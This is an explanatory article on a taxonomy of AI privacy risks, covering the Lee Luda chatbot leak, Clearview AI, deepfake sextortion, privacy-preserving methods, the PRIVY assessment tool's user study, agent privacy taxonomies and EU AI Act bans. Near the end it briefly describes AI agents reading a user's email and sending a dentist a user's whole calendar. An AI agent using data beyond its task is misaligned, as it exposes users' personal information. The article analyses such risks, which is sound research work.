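Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, trained the chatbot Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) on people's real conversations, and the chatbot then revealed some of their names, nicknames and home addresses in its replies. No hacker had to break in, because a language model can store fragments of its training text and reproduce them for a stranger. Stronger passwords don't prevent this, so the developer has to clean the data before training, filter the replies or retrain the model. The paper's verdict of "exacerbated"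 seems right because AI opened a new route for the leak.

The company also made a more ordinary mistake, closer to Verkada's than to the one involving the chatbot. Cho reported in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy* that the company admitted failing to protect personal information in development records it had shared on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code.

The South Korean authorities' case against Scatter Lab covered much more than the leak. The company had used two of its other apps to take about 9.4 billion sentences written by about 600,000 users of the messaging service KakaoTalk. The privacy regulator found eight violations and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* (2021). The penalties came to about 172 won (15 US cents) per user.

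In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, Scatter Lab had failed to get clear, meaningful consent, and the court rejected its arguments that the data was sufficiently pseudonymised and that the training was scientific research. The case is under appeal. In the taxonomy's terms, the court objected to exclusion and secondary use, which would have been wrong even if Lee Luda had never leaked an address.

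In another case of worsened insecurity, gig workers hired to label images from iRobot's household robots leaked some of the images online. Google also left its messaging app Allo without end-to-end encryption, because encryption would have stopped its AI assistant from reading the chats. Allo doesn't quite fit the definition of insecurity, which involves carelessness, since Google chose weaker protection deliberately to make a feature work.

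**Increased accessibility** means making sensitive information easier for a wider audience to reach. It differs from disclosure, in which data goes to particular recipients. AI developers routinely publish datasets so that others can train models and check their work, but anyone can download them. In a separate OkCupid incident, someone uploaded the details of almost 70,000 members, including location, sexual preferences and drug use, to a site for sharing research, to help others model dating behaviour.

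The paper gives no example of a privacy risk that AI leaves unchanged, and AI seems to play only a small part in this case, since a sociologist might have wanted the same data to analyze in a spreadsheet. An example of an unchanged risk is easy to find under Solove's broader definition. The Enterprivacy guide describes a court that puts its proceedings online in searchable form without removing personal details.

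### Clearview AI, step by step

One product can fall under several of the paper's risk categories. Clearview AI, for example, copied three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and many other sites to train its face recognition model. It offered police a way to match a stranger's photograph to that person's online presence, and police reportedly used it to identify Black Lives Matter protesters.

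Lee and colleagues use Clearview to illustrate exclusion and identification. They don't publish a list of labels for each incident, so the coders may have given Clearview others. In the table, "paper" marks these two labels, and "added" marks others that follow from applying the paper's definitions to the same facts.

| Step | Label | Verdict | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping the photographs | Exclusion | Exacerbated | Paper |
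| Scraping the photographs | Secondary use | Exacerbated | Added |
| Matching a face to web pages | Identification | Created | Paper |
| Giving police the match | Disclosure | Exacerbated | Added |
| Police use at protests | Surveillance | Exacerbated | Added |

Clearview scraped people's photographs without their permission, and its model needed so many that asking everyone would have been impractical. This scale makes the exclusion worse than it would be for a company that holds data on only a few people. The scraping also counts as secondary use, because people had posted the pictures for friends or customers, not to train a tool for the police.

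In discussing identification, Lee, Das and their co-authors stress that Clearview claims to recognise people in hats or glasses, or from part of a face. Detectives could always circulate a photograph and ask whether anyone knew the person, but they could not compare it with three billion others. "Exacerbated" would also be a reasonable label for this and for other identification from poor images.

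The paper says AI worsens the risk of disclosure, whereas it says AI created the risk in the case of Myanmar's cameras. Companies already gave police personal information, but Clearview can give them information about far more people. AI worsens surveillance for the same reason as in the case of the South Korean airport photographs. Police filmed protests before AI, but footage of strangers is more worth keeping when software can identify them.

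Neither increased accessibility nor intrusion fits the Clearview case well. Clearview makes old photographs far easier to find, which is increased accessibility in Solove's sense, but the case falls outside the paper's narrower working definition because Clearview keeps its database private. Intrusion is a poor fit because a protester in a crowd has little solitude to disturb.

The labels are useful here because the risks they name need different remedies. If everyone in Clearview's database had consented, there would be no exclusion or secondary use, but police could still identify people at a march. Banning police use would protect the marchers, but Clearview would still have the photographs.

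### The four categories without incidents

Lee and colleagues also forecast how AI might affect the four of Solove's categories that they dropped.

**Blackmail** is coercing someone by threatening to disclose private or sensitive information. The authors found no cases of it in their dataset, but they expected generative AI to create new forms by fabricating convincing evidence, and they thought AI might worsen existing forms by searching large amounts of data for compromising material. Blackmail with fabricated images was already happening when they took their snapshot of the database. Two months earlier, in June 2023, the FBI warned that criminals were altering people's social media pictures with AI to extort them, as reported in The Verge's *Blackmailers are using deepfaked nudes to bully and extort victims, warns FBI*.

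The evidence has grown since then. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British group that works against child abuse imagery, found that fakes were closely linked to financial "sextortion", or blackmail with sexual images. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ quoted it as saying that offenders no longer need to obtain a real intimate picture. In October 2026 Canada's national tipline said that people were using AI to make sexualised fakes of children and extort money from them (Desai, 2026, *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens*). Later that month an authority in the United Arab Emirates advised families to limit access to their personal images (The National, 2026, *UAE parents urged to step up online safety over AI-generated images*).

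None of this shows how much blackmail AI causes. A British helpline for children received 1,894 reports of nude or sexual images in 2025, up 66% in a year, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026). Analysts confirmed abuse imagery in 1,175 of them, and more than a third of those involved sextortion. These figures don't separate fakes from real pictures, and offenders were extorting teenagers with real pictures before they had AI.

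There are now cases of blackmail involving AI. "Exacerbated" is the safer label for this risk, because blackmail is an old threat that can now reach children who never sent anyone a picture. The definition of blackmail also needs a small change to cover fakes, since a blackmailer using one has no private information to disclose.

**Interrogation**, in Solove's taxonomy, means questioning or probing someone for personal information. The Enterprivacy guide's example is a job interviewer who asks about marital status. The paper defines it more narrowly, as covertly collecting data while someone is being actively questioned, as in a lie detector test. The authors forecast that chatbots could create new risks by imitating people and drawing out information. They also forecast that emotion-reading software could worsen existing risks by analysing a person's tone or eye movements.

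One of the paper's incidents, DeepScore's analysis of voices for signs of deception, comes close to interrogation. It meets the paper's definition if the insurers' and lenders' customers were answering questions at the time and did not know about the analysis.

A warning by Australia's online safety regulator partly supports the forecast about chatbots. Digital Watch's *Australia’s regulator warns of growing AI-powered sextortion threat* says that offenders can now use AI-generated personas, better scripts and cloned voices to win a victim's trust, but it describes a technique rather than a particular case.

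**Breach of confidentiality** also seems to have no recorded cases partly because of how the paper defines it. Solove defines it as breaking a promise to keep someone's information confidential. Lee and colleagues limit it to cases where one person confides in another and finds that the other has shared the information. They forecast that attackers would use chatbots that seem trustworthy to collect secrets, such as those about health or money, and then share them.

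Under the broader definition, the dataset already contained possible examples. Flo, a period-tracking app, promised to keep its users' data private, then allegedly told Facebook and others when users were menstruating or hoping to get pregnant. Lee and co-authors label this exposure. The FTC's 2026 allegations against OkCupid also describe a broken promise, but they concern events from 2014.

The chatbot Lee Luda may fit even the narrow definition. Anyone who shared a chat with Scatter Lab's apps also handed over messages that someone else had written to them, perhaps in confidence. Lee Luda then revealed personal details from such conversations to strangers. AI made that worse because a chatbot can repeat a secret to anyone who talks to it, while a friend who gossips reaches only a few people.

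**Decisional interference** is unwanted influence or constraint on a person's choices. Solove was thinking mainly of governments, but Lee, Das and their co-authors extend the idea to companies. They forecast more personalised political propaganda, wider online censorship, and recommendation systems that steer people towards what an advertiser or a campaign wants.

If steering by advertisers counts, the shop screens with personalised advertisements were arguably already a case, and much of online advertising would count too. A narrower reading, closer to the Enterprivacy guide's example of a payment company that declines transactions for contraceptives, would keep the category useful. Influence is harder to document than a refused payment, because a reporter can show that a voter received a tailored message but can rarely show that it changed the voter's choice. A database built from news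 reports would tend to miss cases of influence even if they were common.

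## Use in privacy assessment and AI governance

When the taxonomy appeared, developers already had several methods for protecting privacy in AI, some of them presented as "privacy-preserving" machine learning. Lee and colleagues argue that each method addresses only some of the twelve risks.

### What the usual methods miss

**Differential privacy** adds random noise during training, so that a model comes out much the same whether or not any one person's data went in. In its basic form, a training procedure M is differentially private if the following holds for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set of results S:

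Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε means strong protection. At ε = 0.1, adding one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about a tenth.

Federated learning trains a model on many people's own devices. The raw data stays on each device, and the developer combines the model updates that the devices send back.

Both methods mainly protect the people whose data trains the model. The paper's counterexample is a "criminality classifier", a system that supposedly predicts from a photograph of someone's face how likely they are to be a criminal. A developer could build one with federated learning, so that no training photograph left its owner's phone. Police could still run the finished model on anyone, and its predictions would be just as baseless. The physiognomy risk would remain, as would exclusion and disclosure if the developer used people's faces or shared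 the predictions without consent. Differential privacy wouldn't help a suspect either, because the inequality above covers people in the training data and the suspect probably isn't one of them.

Google once planned to replace advertising cookies with a system called Federated Learning of Cohorts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, opposed it. Lee and colleagues cite the system as an example of a technical method used in place of stronger protection.

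**Model audits** test a finished model for leaks. The tool Privacy Meter, for example, measures how well an attacker could tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on HIV patients' records, a correct guess reveals that the person has HIV. A bad result may persuade the developer not to release the model, but it comes too late to stop the developer from taking people's data without asking.

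Ethics checklists prompt developers to think about harm before they build or release something. Deon, a checklist for data science projects, includes questions about how a team collects, stores and analyses personally identifiable information. Microsoft's Harms Modeling uses worksheets and design exercises. Lee and colleagues accept that these tools cover more of the twelve risks than the technical methods do, but they object that the questions treat privacy as one general problem, so a developer who doesn't already see physiognomy or deepfakes as privacy risks won't consider them when answering.

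Lee, Das and their co-authors add that all these methods have value and that developers should keep using them. They object only to the claim that such methods are enough to make AI "privacy-preserving". This modest conclusion seems right, because a customer who sees "privacy-preserving" on a product can't be expected to know that differential privacy, for example, wasn't designed to stop deepfakes.

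The paper doesn't cover how each privacy method applies to the twelve risks, or which of its 321 incidents each might have prevented. These methods would probably have helped in some of the incidents. For example, differential privacy limits the kind of memorisation that led the chatbot Lee Luda to repeat people's addresses, though it is less effective when the same address appears in many people's messages.

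Other researchers have since made similar complaints. Help Net Security's *Most AI privacy research looks the wrong way* describes five kinds of privacy incident. Researchers have studied models repeating their training text more than the other kinds, which include leaks through connected tools and guesses about sensitive traits. In *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker recalls that researchers in 2015 used differential privacy and federated learning to stop models leaking training data. The speaker cites an agent going through someone's email as an example of a more serious problem in 2025.

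### Compliance as a motive and a ceiling

A checklist's usefulness depends on what the person filling it in already knows. Lee, Gao and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. Most of the practitioners knew little about AI-specific risks, and they saw privacy work as guarding against predefined intrusions that AI might make worse.

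Regulation was a main reason practitioners did privacy work. According to *Privacy in the Age of AI*, the team's summary in *Communications of the ACM*, legal and policy requirements let them put privacy first even when it conflicted with other goals, such as a model's performance. But the requirements also discouraged them from looking further once a product met the minimum standard. Neither those standards nor the audits and design references practitioners used were specific to AI.

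Thirty-five interviews can't show how common this is across the industry, but they suggest that publishing a better list of risks won't change much by itself, because people need a reason to use it. If compliance drives privacy work, the list will probably be most useful in documents that companies already have to write.

### Privy

The obvious place to use the taxonomy is in a *privacy impact assessment*, a structured report on how a product may harm privacy and how to reduce the harm. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRIVY*, describe a tool that builds the twelve categories into such an assessment. They first tested a prototype with 11 practitioners, who wanted the tool to tie each risk to a specific feature of their product, help them prioritize risks, and help with solutions as well as problems.

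The finished version takes a user through five steps:

1. Describe the product, the data it needs and an example of its use.
2. List intended and unintended uses, with the people who would benefit from them or exploit them.
3. Summarise what the AI can do and what it requires.
4. Choose risks from the twelve categories, explain how each could arise and whom it would affect, and rank them. Definitions and links to real incidents are on hand.
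5. Write a plan for reducing each risk.

Privy then compiles the answers into a report that the user can share.

The authors made two versions, a worksheet in Google Docs and a web tool. In the web tool, a language model, GPT-4.1, suggests uses and drafts an example of each of the twelve risks for the product being assessed. For the fifth step, the model only generates questions, so that users have to think of the remedies themselves.

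To compare the versions, Lee, Yang and their co-authors recruited 24 people who build AI products but are not privacy experts. Twelve used each version. Each person assessed one of two imaginary products. The first was a meeting assistant that watches and listens to online meetings and sends out a summary. The second was a social media feature that picks the audience for a post from instructions such as "+friends in music groups, -relatives". Participants had 25 minutes to describe the three risks they thought most important and 15 minutes to plan what to do about them. One worksheet user pointed out that managers could use the meeting assistant to judge how engaged their staff were.

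Thirteen privacy experts then rated the 24 reports without knowing which version had produced them. They marked their agreement with a series of statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), where 3 means "slightly disagree" and 4 means "slightly agree".

| Experts' average rating | AI-assisted | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
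| The risk could have a severe impact | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| The plan addresses the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The plan is a good starting point for the team | 4.69 | 3.42 |
| The plan is specific to the product | 4.96 | 3.46 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

The AI-assisted reports did better on every measure, and all the differences were statistically significant. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and is well behind today's models, so a current model might do even better.

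According to the abstract, experts judged the assessments to be of high quality. That description fits the risks practitioners identified better than their plans for addressing them. With the worksheet, the experts' average rating for every aspect of the plans was closer to "slightly disagree" than to "slightly agree". The practitioners were much more confident, and across both versions they rated their plans effective for 56 of the 72 risks (78%). People without privacy training seem able to identify a reasonable risk when given a list, but not to tell whether they have fixed it.

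The two versions scored almost the same for usability, 76.04 and 75.63 out of 100, with no significant difference (p = 0.953). But each group had only 12 people, and the 95% interval for the difference extends about 14 points in either direction, so one version could be noticeably easier to use without the study detecting it.

A bigger limitation for judging the taxonomy is that both versions contained all twelve categories, so the experiment can show only what a language model adds to them. With an ordinary assessment form, the worksheet users might have scored 2 for relevance, or they might have scored the same 4.06. A third group using such a form would have shown how much the categories contribute.

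The study also had no reports written by the model alone for comparison. The model had already drafted a tailored example of every risk, so some of the AI-assisted group's advantage may come from participants accepting good text without understanding the risks much better. Participants worked in a paid 90-minute session with no product deadline, whereas the earlier interviews suggest that much of the problem is motivation at work.

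*Envisioning and Mitigating Privacy Risks for Consumer-Facing AI Product Concepts* (Lee, 2026) presents Privy as a way for teams to write a "first draft" before they involve privacy experts. The results support this use more strongly than they would support using Privy without experts.

Lee, Yang and colleagues argue in a policy paper, also called *PRIVY*, that product teams, lawyers, outside auditors and regulators could share PRIVY reports. Because every report uses the same categories, policymakers could also pool them and look for recurring risks. Pooling would require hundreds of teams to apply the labels in the same way, but the high agreement scores for the original taxonomy came from two researchers who had practised together. A product team with 25 minutes may well put a smart doorbell under surveillance while another team puts it under intrusion, and the pooled figures would then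 partly reflect differences in labelling.

### Uptake outside the team

The IAPP's analysis, by two lawyers at Brazilian firms, calls the taxonomy a "great starting point" for building risk assessment models. It says the twelve risks come from Solove's original sixteen, but only eleven do. Its own list marks the twelfth, phrenology/physiognomy, as new.

The taxonomy's one-line summaries leave out the cases where AI made no difference. According to the entry for exclusion, AI worsens the failure to inform people, but it had no effect in about half of the paper's exclusion cases. Someone who built a risk model from the summary alone would expect AI to contribute to every such failure, and might look for a technical fix when the company only needed to tell its customers what it was doing.

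Academic researchers Billiris, Gill and Bandara (2025) also included the taxonomy paper in their review of 45 studies published between 2020 and 2025, *Privacy in the Age of AI* (unrelated to the magazine article of that name). They gave the paper full marks for quality.

However, they wrongly credit the paper with showing that poorly secured connections to AI systems let intruders reach sensitive data, and with measuring how common these weaknesses are. Lee and colleagues did not test any systems. The mistake may come from misnumbered studies, but it is a reason not to treat a citation as proof that anyone has used the twelve categories.

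### Later classifications

Billiris and colleagues' own classification groups 19 risks under the dataset, the model, the infrastructure around it, and insiders such as employees. Most are weaknesses or attacks, such as poor anonymisation, configuration errors and training data memorisation, whereas the twelve categories in Lee and colleagues' taxonomy mostly describe what happens to a person.

A security engineer assessing Lee Luda with the 19 risks would record memorisation and insufficient anonymisation, which point fairly directly to things to fix. The twelve categories add exclusion and secondary use, the wrongs that mattered most in court. The 19 risks have no obvious place for a fabricated nude or a physiognomy classifier, because both can do harm even when every database is secure and every setting is correct.

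Billiris and colleagues call human error the most significant risk, at 9.45% of mentions. All 45 studies mention it, and the 19 risks have 476 mentions in total. The percentage therefore measures how often researchers mention human error, which is even further from measuring harm than the incident counts in the taxonomy paper.

A more recent list covers AI agents, which act for a user by reading email, making bookings or dealing with other software. MLCommons, an industry consortium, published a first draft of its *Agent Privacy Risk Taxonomy* on October 1, 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*, the draft sorts the ways an agent can mishandle personal information into 25 types across five domains and gives a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the resulting harm. The draft also builds on Solove's taxonomy, as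 well as risk frameworks from NIST, the American standards agency.

The MLCommons working group wants agents to use only the data they need for what the user intended. If an agent asked to book a dentist's appointment sends the dentist the user's whole calendar, this counts as disclosure under the taxonomy's twelve categories, as does a hospital handing over 1.6 million records. For someone testing agents, it matters more that the agent shared data the task didn't require, and that the message on the user's screen may have looked harmless. Few people had an assistant that could do this when the paper's incidents took place.

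MLCommons aims to have benchmarks based on its list in 2027. A benchmark needs behaviour that a tester can set up and score, and the taxonomy's twelve categories are too broad for that. They are more useful earlier, when a team is still deciding whether to build the product.

### The EU's banned practices

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and its original bans have applied since February 2025. Negotiators agreed on them in December 2023, before the paper appeared at CHI, so any overlap with the taxonomy is not evidence that the paper influenced the bans. The table pairs each ban with the categories that fit it best under the paper's definitions.

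| Practice | Closest categories |
|---|---|
| Building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Exclusion, secondary use, identification |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Phrenology/physiognomy |
| Using biometric data to deduce race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Phrenology/physiognomy |
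| Predicting crime solely from someone's profile or personality traits | Phrenology/physiognomy, aggregation |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Identification, surveillance |
| Social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Aggregation, secondary use |
| Seriously harmful manipulation, or exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Decisional interference |

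The EU's later ban on nudification tools corresponds to exposure.

The criminality classifier would probably be illegal under the crime prediction ban, at least if police relied on it alone. Training it by federated learning would not make it legal. A company selling a product like the "Gaydar" classifier could not defend it by proving that it works, because the ban on deducing sexual orientation also applies to correct deductions. This ban therefore avoids the difficulty of defining physiognomy by its errors.

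Many of the bans depend on who uses the system and where. An employer may not use AI to read emotions in workers' voices, but the same ban would not stop an insurer from analysing customers' voices as DeepScore did. Other parts of the Act might still apply. The ban on live identification by police does not cover comparing an old photograph with a database. Clearview's problem under Article 5 would be the scraping that built its database.

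The twelve categories have no such limits, but they also don't define which uses are unacceptable, so a product team in Europe would need the law for that. Article 5 doesn't address insecurity, disclosure or increased accessibility, which the EU handles mainly through its general data protection law, so the team would still need another list for those risks.
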